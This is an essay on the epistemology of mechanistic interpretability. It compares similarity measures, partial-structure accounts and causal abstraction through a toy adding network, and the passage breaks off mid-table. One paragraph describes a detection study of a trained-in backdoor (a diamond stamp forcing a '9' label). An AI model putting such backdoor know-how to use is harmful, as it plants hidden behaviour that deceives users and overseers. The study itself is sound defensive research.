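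CKA is computed from two tables, X and Y, and doesn't take as input the mapping from network parts to variables that a mechanistic model needs. Suppose a network has one direction that carries x + y and another that carries z. One researcher assigns the directions to the variables correctly and another swaps them. Both would compute CKA from the same two tables and get a score of 1, so the score can't confirm either mapping. More generally, CKA(XQ, Y) = CKA(X, Y) if Q is any rotation of the activation space, and in one experiment, rotating the mappings left the CKA scores unchanged.

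A researcher can specify the mapping by hand, comparing one variable with one direction at a time. CKA is then the squared correlation between two columns of numbers. If the direction at L carries exactly x + y, hypothesis A scores 1 over the thousand inputs and hypothesis B scores 1/4, because x + y and y + z have a correlation of one half. This evidence is useful, but it has the same limits as evidence from a probe. If L instead holds x, y and z in three separate directions, both hypotheses score 1/√3, or about 0.58, when compared with L as a whole.

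### Similar geometry, different mechanism

Grujičić uses the disagreement between measures to argue that RSA underdetermines mechanism, meaning that more than one mechanism fits its results. She is criticizing scientists and philosophers who treat image-recognition networks as mechanistic explanations of human vision, so here the network is the model and the brain is the target. Correlation ignores the overall strength of a response, whereas Euclidean distance counts it. Scientists who choose either measure therefore assume something about how the brain tells objects apart, usually without checking whether later brain areas use response strength.

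She illustrates this with a 2014 brain-imaging study of the fusiform face area, in which people saw faces turned to five different angles. The researchers wanted to know whether neurons there each prefer a single view or respond alike to mirror-image views. The data favoured the single-view hypothesis when they measured dissimilarity by correlation, but they could not distinguish between the two hypotheses when they used Euclidean distance.

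Grujičić also argues that matching geometry does not show that two systems respond to the same properties. People recognise objects mainly by shape, whereas many image networks rely on texture. If objects with similar textures also tend to have similar shapes, people and these networks will sort the same images in much the same way. She therefore rejects Kieval's 2022 inference from matching geometries to shared causal patterns.

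Grujičić's argument about the choice of measure is less serious for someone studying an artificial network, who can double the strength of a response at one layer and check whether later layers respond differently. She calls interventions on the neural population the gold standard for testing whether a measure is relevant. Her argument about shape and texture is harder to answer because it applies whichever measure the researcher picks. A mechanistic model could reproduce the network's whole table of dissimilarities and still be wrong about what the units respond to.

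Weisberg and Grujičić also disagree about what makes a good how-possibly model. By Weisberg's standard, an image network that labels pictures as people do would be a good how-possibly model of vision, whatever its mechanism. Grujičić thinks such a model should also narrow down the mechanisms worth investigating, as Schelling's did. That seems the better requirement for mechanistic models, since matching outputs does little to narrow down the possible mechanisms.

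### Testing for a shared interpretation

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva use similarity for a more modest purpose, to determine whether two networks carry out the same procedure without trying to identify it. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To test this, they make variants of each network by changing components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the procedure alone. In each of n rounds they check whether network 1's activations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of network 2, and then do the same for network 2. Two sets of activations are close if a linear function can predict each from the other. If s is the total number of times the answer is yes, then

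congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

When each network is always closer to its own variants than to the other network, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. When its own variants are no closer than the other network, the answer is yes about half the time, and s/n and congruity are both about 1.

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks whose procedures they knew. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 once, four based on sorting and two on counting. They coded each procedure as a transformer and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure and low between networks with different ones. It also reflected how closely related the procedures were, averaging 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

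The next test used GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language networks, and a task in which the network completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 networks and a different one in the Pythia networks. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the smaller Pythia networks were unexpectedly close to GPT-2 networks. These results were compared with circuits found by other researchers, which could be wrong.

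Sun and Toneva's last experiment had even less to check its result against. It compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts the next token in ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. They had expected the higher scores because predicting those tokens depends mostly on grammar. The result is plausible, but a guess about which tokens depend on grammar is weak support for a claim about mechanism.

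A high score between two networks does not provide an interpretation of either. If someone has already shown how one of them works, the score is a reason to think that the other works in the same way. If the account of the first network is wrong, the same mistake will carry over. The method also needs a circuit before it can start, since the experimenters must know which components they can safely change. Sun and Toneva prove that the distance between two interpretations is at most

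κ₁ + κ₂ + (distance between the activations) + (error terms).

Here κ is the greatest distance between two networks that implement the same interpretation. A very abstract interpretation fits many different networks, so its κ is large. The bound then allows the interpretations to differ even when the activations match perfectly.

To apply the method to the adding network, a researcher could build one network that adds x and y first and another that adds y and z first, and compare each with the network under study. A match with only the first network would favour hypothesis A over B. It would not rule out other procedures that nobody had thought to build.

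### Explaining one network by studying another

Companies often give outsiders access to a language network's outputs but not its weights or activations. Researchers may then study an open network instead and hope that their findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tests whether similarity between networks justifies this. The study used eleven networks from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, all released in 2024 or 2025. It could not include the GPT-5 and Claude families, which do not provide the probabilities its method needs.

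Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they measured how strongly a network favoured one answer over the other by taking the difference between the two log-probabilities. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much this preference changed, which they call the sentence's attribution. For every pair of networks, they computed r², the share of the variation in one network's numbers explained by a straight-line relation with the other's.

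The median r² was 0.718 for predictions but 0.451 for attributions. Shuffled attributions gave 0.175 and repeated runs gave at least 0.913, so the attributions agreed more than expected by chance but much less than repeated runs did. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the median for attributions to 0.168.

The gap between the r² of 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions mostly reflects agreement about the answers, which weakens Chlenski and colleagues' claim that networks which agree on an answer often disagree about why. Each question has a correct answer of yes or no, and networks that are mostly right will usually give the same one, which alone raises r² for predictions. In Chlenski and colleagues' further analysis, the median r² within the "yes" group was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions, and within the "no" group it was 0.407 and 0.429. When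 both networks were right, attributions agreed more than predictions did. Even so, an r² of 0.451 is too low to assume that an explanation of one network holds for another.

The internal measurements are more damaging to similarity as evidence. Across the five open networks examined internally, the median r² for average attention to each sentence was 0.904. But one network's attention barely predicted which sentences affected another network's answer (median r² of 0.002). Deleting a sentence also moved the final activations by similar amounts in different networks (0.843), but how far the change pointed towards one answer or the other was much less similar (0.201). Comparing only attention, or only the size of the change, would have greatly overestimated how alike these networks were.

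An open network can still be a useful guide to a closed one in some cases. On the one-third of questions where a single passage sentence strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's own answer, Qwen picked out the sentence that most affected GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time. Chance would give 29%, and choosing by shared words gave 63%. On the remaining questions, Qwen's success rate was 47%.

These attributions concern parts of the prompt, and Chlenski and colleagues say that they don't fully explain a network's internal mechanism. For example, an adding network that adds x and y first will respond the same way as one that adds y and z first when someone removes any of the three numbers. The two networks will have the same predictions and attributions, even though hypothesis A is true of the first and hypothesis B is true of the second.

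### Comparing networks by their weights

All the measures so far depend on a sample of inputs, so they can miss a mechanism that operates only on inputs outside the sample. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, avoid this by computing similarity from the weights alone. They can do so only for a special class of networks, in which multiplication replaces the usual non-linear functions. A typical layer computes

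output = D(W₁x ⊙ W₂x)

where x is the input with a constant 1 added, D, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Every output is then a polynomial in the inputs, and its coefficients (which together form a tensor) determine what the network computes on every possible input. Tensor similarity is

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ · ‖B‖)

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the average product of the two networks' outputs over random inputs from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. An algebraic shortcut gives this average exactly, without running the networks on any inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the score is 1 only if one network's output is always the same positive multiple of the other's.

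Researchers tested tensor similarity on a network that read house numbers. During training, they stamped a small black diamond on some images and labelled those images "9", which gave the network a backdoor that worked 96% of the time. Accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They then measured how sharply each method separated versions of the network saved before the backdoor from versions saved after it. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a separation of 0.09. The same comparison on stamped images gave 0.62, but an investigator would have to know about the diamond to run it. Tensor similarity gave 0.24 without any images, and 0.43 for the "9" output alone.

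In another experiment, the digit 9 was added to and removed from the training images. Tensor similarity for the 9 output clearly separated the stages trained with 9s from those without, whereas CKA on the network's outputs gave a weaker, more ambiguous result. In a further experiment, a network learning modular addition kept reorganising after its accuracy on new examples had reached 100%.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that their measure, tensor similarity, can verify whether two networks compute the same function. This is weaker than their claim that it can verify whether the networks execute "identical internal logic". For example, a network that adds x and y first and one that adds y and z first have a tensor similarity of exactly 1, because both compute x + y + z.

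The measure is more informative when applied to part of a network. Comparing only what the two networks compute at L (x + y in one and y + z in the other) gives a score of 1/2. A researcher could therefore write hypothesis A's claim about L as a polynomial and compare it with what the network computes up to L. A score of 1 would prove that L carries a positive multiple of x + y on every input, which no finite set of test examples could prove. A similar comparison for the rest of the network would show how it uses the value at L.

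Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues have not yet compared paths through a network, which they describe as a natural next step. They acknowledge that their experiments show more clearly that something has changed than which components changed it. The researcher would also have to decide beforehand which site and direction to compare. The proof would not apply to most of today's leading language networks, because their non-linear functions are not polynomials.

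## Partial isomorphism

Calculating Weisberg's score requires a count of what a mechanistic model has missed, which researchers rarely have. Some philosophers of science prefer to record explicitly what they don't know, by marking each possible relation among a system's parts as holding, failing or undecided. Newton da Costa, Steven French, Otávio Bueno and others developed this framework for scientific theories, mainly in physics, and Bueno and French's *How Theories Represent* (2011) uses it to build an account of scientific representation. The examples here extend the framework to the adding network, an application these philosophers did not propose.

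### Structures and mappings

A structure is a set of objects with one or more relations among them. In the adding network, the objects could be the inputs x, y and z, the site L and the output O, and the relation could be "directly influences". Mathematically, such a relation is just the set of pairs of objects that stand in it. Frigg and Votsis (2011) point out that structures in this sense have no "material" component, so it makes no difference whether the objects are neurons or planets.

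An isomorphism is a one-to-one pairing f of the objects in two structures such that, for every relation R in the first and its counterpart R′ in the second,

R(a, b) if and only if R′(f(a), f(b)).

A homomorphism is looser. It may send several objects to the same one, it may leave objects of the second structure unused, and the condition runs in one direction only:

if R(a, b), then R′(f(a), f(b)).

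Isomorphism is too strict a standard for a deliberately simplified model. A mechanistic model with five parts cannot correspond one to one with a network of ten thousand neurons. Bueno, French and Ladyman (2002), in *On Representing the Relationship between the Mathematical and the Empirical*, discuss the same difficulty in physics, where structures extracted from data generally have a different number of objects from the structures in theories. A researcher could first divide the network into five parts, but a small discrepancy could still break the isomorphism. Hypothesis A would no longer be isomorphic to the network if z had an influence on L, even one too weak to change any answer.

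### Marking what is undecided

Physicists sometimes model a gas as a collection of billiard balls. They take the balls' mass and velocity to correspond to those of the atoms, and they ignore the balls' colour. They may not know whether other features of the balls correspond to anything in the gas (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Da Costa, Bueno and French (2005) think science is usually in this condition, with some results holding, others failing, and several issues still open.

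The framework expresses this by splitting a relation into three lists:

R = ⟨R₁, R₂, R₃⟩

- R₁ contains the pairs that stand in the relation.
- R₂ contains the pairs that do not.
- R₃ contains the pairs for which this is undecided.

Every possible pair is on exactly one list. Such a relation is a partial relation, and a set of objects with partial relations is a partial structure. If R₃ is empty, R is an ordinary relation.

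The five objects in the adding network make 25 ordered pairs. The order of computation rules out 18 of them, which go into R₂. For example, the output cannot influence an input. Seven possible forward influences remain, three from the inputs to L, one from L to O, and three from the inputs to O by some route that bypasses L.

Suppose that hypothesis A is right and that a researcher runs four tests. She changes x, y and z one at a time and observes whether the activation at L changes. Then she replaces the activation at L and observes whether the output changes. Her record looks like this:

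| Influence | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Record after four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| x → L | yes | no | holds |
| y → L | yes | yes | holds |
| z → L | no | yes | fails |
| L → O | yes | yes | holds |
| x → O, bypassing L | no | yes | undecided |
| y → O, bypassing L | no | no | undecided |
| z → O, bypassing L | yes | no | undecided |

A "fails" entry needs more evidence than a "holds" entry. A single change in x that changes L shows that x influences L. Showing that z does not influence L requires varying z for every combination of x and y, which takes all thousand inputs. Nobody can do this for a language network, so a "fails" entry there generalises from a sample. French (2021), in *Identity Conditions, Idealisations and Isomorphisms*, allows for this by defining R₁ as the pairs that "we take" to stand in the relation and R₂ as the pairs that we take not to.

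### Comparing the record with a mechanistic model

A partial isomorphism is a one-to-one pairing f between two partial structures that satisfies two conditions:

R₁(a, b) if and only if R₁′(f(a), f(b))

R₂(a, b) if and only if R₂′(f(a), f(b))

Since every pair is on one of the three lists, these conditions also match undecided pairs with undecided pairs. Taken literally, they imply that hypothesis A is not partially isomorphic to the researcher's record, because all seven influences are decided in A and only four are decided in the record. If she reduces A to the four claims she has tested and marks the rest as undecided, the reduced version is partially isomorphic to the record.

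Partial homomorphism, which Bueno and his co-authors added to the framework in 2002, suits a mechanistic model that goes further than the evidence. It drops the one-to-one requirement and keeps only half of each condition:

if R₁(a, b), then R₁′(f(a), f(b))

if R₂(a, b), then R₂′(f(a), f(b))

A mapping from the record to hypothesis A passes, because A agrees with all the settled entries and may fill in the unsettled ones. Hypothesis B fails on x → L and z → L if x in the record must correspond to x in B.

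Bueno and colleagues introduced partial homomorphism partly to compare structures with different numbers of objects, but it handles groups of neurons badly. For example, L might consist of two neurons, one affected by x and y and the other only by y. If the mapping sends both to the variable L, then x → L must hold because of the first neuron and fail because of the second. The condition on R₂ requires failures to carry over as well, so when nothing is undecided, a partial homomorphism is stricter than an ordinary homomorphism, although Bueno and colleagues write that it becomes an ordinary one. A researcher can avoid the contradiction by defining influence for whole groups beforehand, for instance by counting x as an influence on L if it affects any neuron there.

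### Counting the compatible structures

Before the four tests, 2⁷ = 128 complete structures were possible, because each of the seven influences could hold or fail. The tests left three influences undecided, so 2³ = 8 of these structures are still compatible with the record. Hypothesis A's diagram is one of the eight.

Da Costa and French use such completions to define a weaker kind of truth. Start with a partial structure and a set P of sentences that scientists already accept. A completion qualifies if it

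1. has the same objects, under the same names,
2. keeps every settled entry and decides all the others, and
3. makes every sentence in P true.

A sentence is quasi-true if it is true in at least one qualifying completion.

If P is empty, all eight completions of the record qualify. But the researcher knows that the network always returns the correct sum, so its output depends on z. Since z does not affect L, it must affect the output some other way. Adding this knowledge to P establishes z → O and leaves four completions. She can test x → O by changing x while holding the activation at L fixed. If hypothesis A is right, the output will not change. Repeating the experiment with y then leaves only one completion.

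Before the last two experiments, "x reaches the output only through L" is quasi-true, and so is its denial. A sentence is therefore quasi-true whenever nobody has ruled it out, which is a low standard for a claim about mechanism. *Science and Partial Truth*, a review of da Costa and French's 2003 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls the move from truth to quasi-truth sound and realistic because scientific representations are always imperfect. That may be a good reason to use quasi-truth in describing science, but it doesn't help anyone decide between a sentence and its denial. The sentence is true in half of the qualifying completions, but that is no reason to think it has an even chance of being true.

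The framework records exactly what researchers have tested. In an ordinary circuit diagram, a missing arrow can mean that someone looked for the influence and found none, or that nobody looked, and the reader can't tell which. A partial structure records these two cases differently. Bueno and colleagues add that the undecided entries suggest where to investigate next, as they do here. Researchers could probably do without the set theory. Lutz (2021) argues in *On French on Theories and Representation* that the approach is formally and practically on a par with the older logical empiricist view of theories that it was meant to replace. Three lists of sentences would presumably work as well for an interpretability researcher as R₁, R₂ and R₃.

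The framework gives no reason to believe anything about the undecided entries and no rule for choosing which relations to record. The missing rule is the more serious problem for hypothesis A, which says that L carries the sum of x and y. Even if the researcher settled all seven influences, her record would show only that x and y affect L. A site that held x and y in two separate directions would produce the same seven entries. To tell the two apart, she would need to record another relation, such as "L has the same activation on these two inputs". That relation holds between (1, 4, 0) and (2, 3, 0) if L carries x + y, but not if L holds x and y separately.

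### Newman's objection

The choice of relations caused trouble for structural accounts of knowledge long before anyone applied them to scientific models. Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that people can know only the structure of the external world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough*, sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

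1. On Russell's view, what we know about some part of the world is that its members stand in relations with a certain structure.
2. Among the members of any large enough collection, there are relations with any structure you like.
3. So as soon as we know how many members there are, logic guarantees that relations with the required structure exist.
4. But we have to discover facts about the external world by observation. Logic alone cannot provide them.
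5. So the only thing left to discover, on Russell's view, is how many members there are.

The second premise follows from the definition of a relation as a list of pairs. Suppose five coins are numbered 1 to 5. The list (1, 4), (2, 4), (4, 5), (3, 5) is a relation among the coins, and it has the same structure as hypothesis A's diagram, with coin 4 in the place of L and coin 5 in the place of O. Five coins have 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 relations among them, one for every possible list of pairs, and 60 of these have hypothesis A's structure. If "the network has the structure of hypothesis A" meant only that some relation among five of its parts has that structure, it would also be true of the coins, which do not add numbers.

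Partial isomorphism seems at first to make the problem worse. Full isomorphism is a special case of it, so, as Bueno and colleagues acknowledge, any two structures have at least as many partial isomorphisms between them as full ones. They reply that scientists never consider every mathematically possible mapping. Practical criteria, such as simplicity or agreement with the successful parts of an earlier theory, rule out the uninteresting ones. This describes physics reasonably well, since physicists usually have an earlier theory for comparison, but someone studying a newly trained network has less to guide them. A preference for simple mappings could also mislead them, because networks do not always use the method people find simplest, as the Fourier method for modular addition showed.

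Most other replies restrict which relations count. One is to admit only natural relations, which reflect real divisions in the world, and exclude arbitrary lists of pairs. Rudolf Carnap tried something similar in 1928 with what he called founded relations. A reader commenting on *Structural Representation Claims, Newman's Objection and the Glub Lemma* (2013), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, mentions a later version, on which some languages describe the world in more fundamental terms than others. The reader notes that its defenders have to explain how anyone could identify these languages and why anyone should care.

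A second reply gives up on defining representation by structure alone. *Structural Representation Again* (2013), another post on the same blog, says that a model represents the world relative to particular relations R₁, R₂ and so on (here whole relations rather than the three lists), and takes this notion as primitive for now. Another comment on the earlier post argues similarly from scientific practice. A scientist who models a particular system has already chosen a limited set of objects and a few relations of interest, so Newman's objection no longer applies. The commenter adds that this leaves no realism to defend, because the description that picks out the relations is often conventional.

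Interpretability researchers can accept limits on which relations count more easily than Russell could, because they don't claim that structure is all anyone can know, and they can choose relations that experiments measure. "Changing x changes the activation at L" is a causal relation. Whether it holds depends on the network, so a researcher can't make it true by drawing up a list of pairs. This seems to me the right answer to Newman's objection about relations, but a version of the objection returns if researchers may count any function of the activations, however complicated, as the site L.

 

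Restricting the relations still does not separate hypothesis A from hypothesis B. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations or other have a given structure, which, as Newman said, is a claim about the number of objects. On the second, we know the structure of the relations between objects but not their identity, and Lutz considers this far from trivial. In the adding network, the diagrams for A and B are isomorphic, because swapping x and z turns one into the other. Even on the second reading, then, someone who knew only the structure of the influences would know that two inputs meet at L and the third joins later, but not which two. To find out, the researcher has to fix in advance that x in the mechanistic model stands for the first number the network receives, y for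 the second and z for the third.

### Pincock's pendulum

Pincock (2005), in *Overextending Partial Structures*, argues that the framework cannot deal with even simple idealizations. One of his examples, as French reports it, is the textbook pendulum, which has no friction or air resistance and swings only through small angles. On a graph of its possible states, it traces the same ellipse forever. A real pendulum slows down, so its path spirals towards the centre. The two paths are not isomorphic, but a defender of partial structures can add an error term that thickens the ellipse into a tube, and then claim a partial isomorphism between the tube and the real path.

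Pincock objects that someone could arrive at exactly the same tube from assumptions with no physical motivation. Both models would have the same partial isomorphism to the real pendulum, although a physicist would trust only the physically motivated one. He concludes that a reasonable account of accuracy cannot ignore how and why scientists introduced a model.

French agrees that these things matter but denies that a formal framework should capture them. Physicists ignore friction because experiments show that they can in most situations, and this reason is not part of the model. In his view, no formalism could contain all the judgements that go into building a model, so partial structures shouldn't be criticised for omitting some of them.

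This is a fair defence of the formalism, but it involves conceding what matters most for mechanistic models. A result at a site that a researcher named beforehand is stronger evidence than a result at one she found after thousands of attempts, yet the records for the two can be identical.

French's treatment of idealization would also mix suppositions with findings. He puts friction and air resistance in R₂ because the model treats the pendulum as if they were absent, although a real pendulum has both. For Schelling's model of segregation, he puts the assumption about people's mild preferences in R₁ because it holds within the model's "as if" story and produces segregation there. He does this in response to Weisberg's objection that much of the explanation depends on such assumptions, yet partial structures leave them out of the part that represents anything. Interpretability researchers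 also make deliberate simplifications. If they entered these in R₁ and R₂ alongside their test results, readers could no longer tell which claims had been tested, so it would be better to list the simplifications separately.

*Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism* (Pero and Suárez, 2016) extends Suárez's objection about misrepresentation to homomorphism, which the philosopher Andreas Bartels had defended. Researchers could still use homomorphism, like isomorphism, as a standard of accuracy.

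### Found or imposed

An isomorphism connects two structures, so something on the network's side has to be a structure. French accepts that a real pendulum is not a structure. Strictly speaking, he says, the partial isomorphism holds between the theoretical model and a model of the data, and other models connect the data model to the phenomenon. He also allows that describing a model as partially isomorphic to the world may be just a way of asserting an intuitive similarity. The data are already partly structured, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because scientists attend to some features and play down others when they measure.

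Unlike a pendulum, a neural network is already a mathematical structure, but its structure at the level a mechanistic model describes depends on which components the researcher picks.

Suppose that a small adding network has two neurons in its middle layer, with activations

a = x + y and b = z,

and that its output is a + b. A researcher who takes the two neurons as her objects finds that x and y influence a, that z influences b, and that both neurons influence the output. Another researcher studies directions in the activations, as many people in the field do, and chooses

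u = a + b and v = a − b.

He finds that all three inputs influence both u and v, and that only u influences the output. She would say that the network adds x and y and then adds z, while he would say that it sums all three inputs in one direction and does not use the other. Their diagrams are not isomorphic, but every entry in both records is correct.

The researchers chose the components, and the network determined which influences hold among them. In a larger network, they would also have to choose how strong an effect must be to count as an influence, since few effects are exactly zero. A different threshold would give a different diagram. A claim of partial isomorphism is therefore incomplete until the researcher states the components, the relation and the threshold, after which she can be wrong about the network. For example, if both researchers agree to study neuron a, a mechanistic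 model in which it carries y + z is false, whichever directions either of them prefers.

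## Causal abstraction

Once a researcher has chosen the components of a network, she needs a rule for connecting them with the parts of her mechanistic model. The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed such a rule for neuroscience in 2011 and called it the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. A model explains how a mechanism works only if

- its variables correspond to components, activities or properties of the mechanism, and
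- the dependencies among its variables correspond to causal relations among those components.

In hypothesis A, the output depends on z and on a variable for x + y, which A assigns to the site L. A meets the requirement if L carries x + y and changing L changes the output as A predicts.

Kaplan and Craver left open how direct the correspondence has to be. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins addressed this in 3M++, an extension of that account. They asked whether an artificial network can be a mechanistic model of a brain, so their target is the brain. Two animals of the same species don't have matching neurons, so it would be unreasonable to require a network's units to match one animal's neurons one by one. 3M++ requires a description detailed enough to produce behaviour from inputs, and it allows the kind of mapping that scientists already need to match one animal's brain with another's.

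Anyone can work out Hypothesis A's output for any three numbers, so it is runnable, unlike a diagram that shows only which parts influence which.

### Intervening and translating

Causal abstraction gives the correspondence a precise form. Let τ be a function that translates the states of a network into states of a mechanistic model, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the mechanistic model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require that for every permitted intervention i,

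τ(network after i) = mechanistic model after ω(i).

Two ways of getting an answer must agree. The researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or she can translate the intervention, carry it out in the mechanistic model and run that.

The translation may ignore details. One of Geiger and colleagues' examples is a task called hierarchical equality, which psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the pairs are alike, in that both match or both don't. An obvious algorithm is to check the first pair, check the second pair and compare the two answers. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues wrote by hand, two neurons deal with the first pair of inputs:

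h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both neurons are at 0 if the inputs are equal; otherwise, one is positive and the other is at 0. The variable "the first pair matches" therefore corresponds to the two neurons together, and the translation sets it to true if their activations are equal and false otherwise. This discards how much the inputs differ and which is larger.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, and assign some of the new coordinates to each variable. To replace a variable's value, they

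1. apply the alignment map to the activations,
2. replace the coordinates that belong to the variable,
3. apply the inverse of the map to get back to ordinary activations, and
4. let the network run on from there.

Researchers usually find the map between the network and the mechanistic model by training it. One method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the map until the network's outputs after interventions match the mechanistic model's predictions as often as possible. The map is therefore chosen to pass the test, which affects how strongly a good score supports the mechanistic model.

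### The test on three numbers

An interchange intervention runs the network on a base input but replaces an activation with the one from a source input. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). Under hypothesis A, L receives 4 + 5 = 9, and the network adds the base's z to get 12. Under hypothesis B, L receives 5 + 6 = 11, and the network adds the base's x to get 12 as well, so this experiment can't distinguish the hypotheses.

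With (4, 5, 7) as the source, A still predicts 12 but B predicts 13. Even this source does not separate B from a third candidate, C, on which L carries x + z:

| Source | A: L carries x + y | B: L carries y + z | C: L carries x + z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 11 + 1 = 12 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| (4, 5, 7) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 12 + 1 = 13 | 11 + 2 = 13 |
| (4, 6, 9) | 10 + 3 = 13 | 15 + 1 = 16 | 13 + 2 = 15 |

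A and B agree whenever x and z change by the same amount between base and source, so a researcher should choose sources that change the three numbers by different amounts.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which the network's output after an intervention equals the mechanistic model's output after the matching intervention. The adding network has a million possible pairs of base and source. If L carries x + y and nothing else, A is correct on all of them and scores 100%, while B is correct on 67,000 and scores 6.7%. These scores separate A from B much more clearly than any measure of similarity did. They also depend on how the network uses L, whereas a probe shows only what someone can read from L.

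A score of 100% still doesn't show that the network has added x and y by the time it reaches L. If L holds x and y in two separate directions and the network adds them later, replacing the whole of L has exactly the same effect on the output. A still counts as a causal abstraction of the network in this case, because the translation from activations to the variable can include the addition. To find out whether the network has added x and y by L, the researcher has to compare the activations there on inputs such as (1, 4, 0) and (2, 3, 0).

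### How much the map may do

The definition of causal abstraction requires an alignment map but says little about what kind. There are roughly four options, from strict to permissive:

- The map leaves the activations alone, so each variable has to correspond to a set of neurons.
- The map is a rotation, so each variable can correspond to a direction or a set of directions.
- The map is a non-linear function of limited size, such as a small auxiliary network.
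- The map is any invertible function.

Each option goes with a different view of how networks store information, and nobody knows which view is right. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, argue that the choice decides the result. They prove that if the map can be any invertible function, causal abstraction rules out almost nothing. The proof makes five assumptions:

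1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations, so the network has lost no information about the input.
3. At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

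Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, as long as the interventions use only values that an actual input or an earlier intervention of the same kind could produce.

The proof builds a map that acts as a lookup table for the algorithm's answers. Suppose someone wants hypothesis B to pass for an adding network whose middle layer still distinguishes all thousand inputs. Their map turns the layer's activations into two coordinates, p and q, each a code number that identifies the whole input. They assign p to the variable y + z. An interchange intervention combines p from the source input with q from the base input. When the two inputs differ, the combination never occurs in a normal run of the network, and there are 999,000 such combinations. The inverse map has to send each one to some activation, but the person building the map can choose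 which. They choose an activation from which the network outputs the sum that B predicts, and assumption 3 guarantees that there is one. B then scores 100%, whatever the network was doing.

Assumption 2 is essential here. In a two-neuron network with a = x + y and b = z, the inputs (1, 4, 0) and (2, 3, 0) produce identical activations, so any intervention on this layer has the same effect on both. B predicts outputs that differ by 1, because under B the network still has to add x. No alignment map can make B fit this network, because x cannot be recovered from a and b.

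This protection may not exist in large networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random initial weights almost surely keeps all inputs distinct at every layer. They also cite evidence that trained networks come close to this. They are less sure that assumption 3 holds, since it can fail in theory when a network has many possible outputs and too few dimensions.

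### From coins to networks

The theorem shows that Newman's objection still applies when relations are required to be causal. That requirement seemed to answer the objection because a researcher can't make an intervention succeed by listing pairs. But the researcher can put that list in the alignment map, and the intervention then succeeds.

Newman's result is the more damaging of the two, because it leaves only the number of objects to discover. An unrestricted alignment with an algorithm still shows that the network gets the right answers and, at the layers concerned, retains the information the algorithm needs. But researchers usually know that the answers are right before they start, and showing that the information is retained falls far short of identifying a mechanism.

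Philosophers of mind raised this problem earlier. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that on a simple account of what it means to carry out a computation, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation, because one can always pair the object's successive states with the computation's. David Chalmers replied that the object must have separate parts that correspond to the computation's parts and interact as the computation requires, including in situations that don't arise. Geiger and colleagues regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, since it applies to accounts that already include causes and counterfactuals.

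### Algorithms found in random networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps of increasing complexity. Their first experiments used hierarchical equality, with each object given as four numbers. A network with three layers of 16 units learned the task to over 99% accuracy. They tested three algorithms against this network. The first computes both equalities before comparing them, the second computes only the first equality as a separate step, and the third copies the first object and then does everything else at once.

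With rotations, the two equality algorithms scored well at the early layers and much worse at the third. With a non-linear map, both scored nearly perfectly at every layer, so whether the network appears to finish checking the pairs early depends on the choice of map. The copying algorithm scored about 50% with every map, as guessing would on a yes-or-no question. Sutter and colleagues' further tests suggest that the first object was still present in the activations and that their non-linear map was too small to use it.

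They also tried the maps on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. These networks are a good null control because a sound test should not find an algorithm in them. With the most complex map, accuracy at the first layer was over 80%.

The results for language networks were more extreme. The task was the name completion that Sun and Toneva used, as in the sentence about John and Mary. The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the name based on that order. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia networks with 31 million to 410 million weights, intervening at the middle layer. Only those with 160 million or more learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with networks of every size, and did so perfectly when the weights were random. The two smallest networks aligned less well after training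 than before.

In the largest network, the researchers followed alignment through training:

| Alignment map | Accuracy as training went on |
|---|---|
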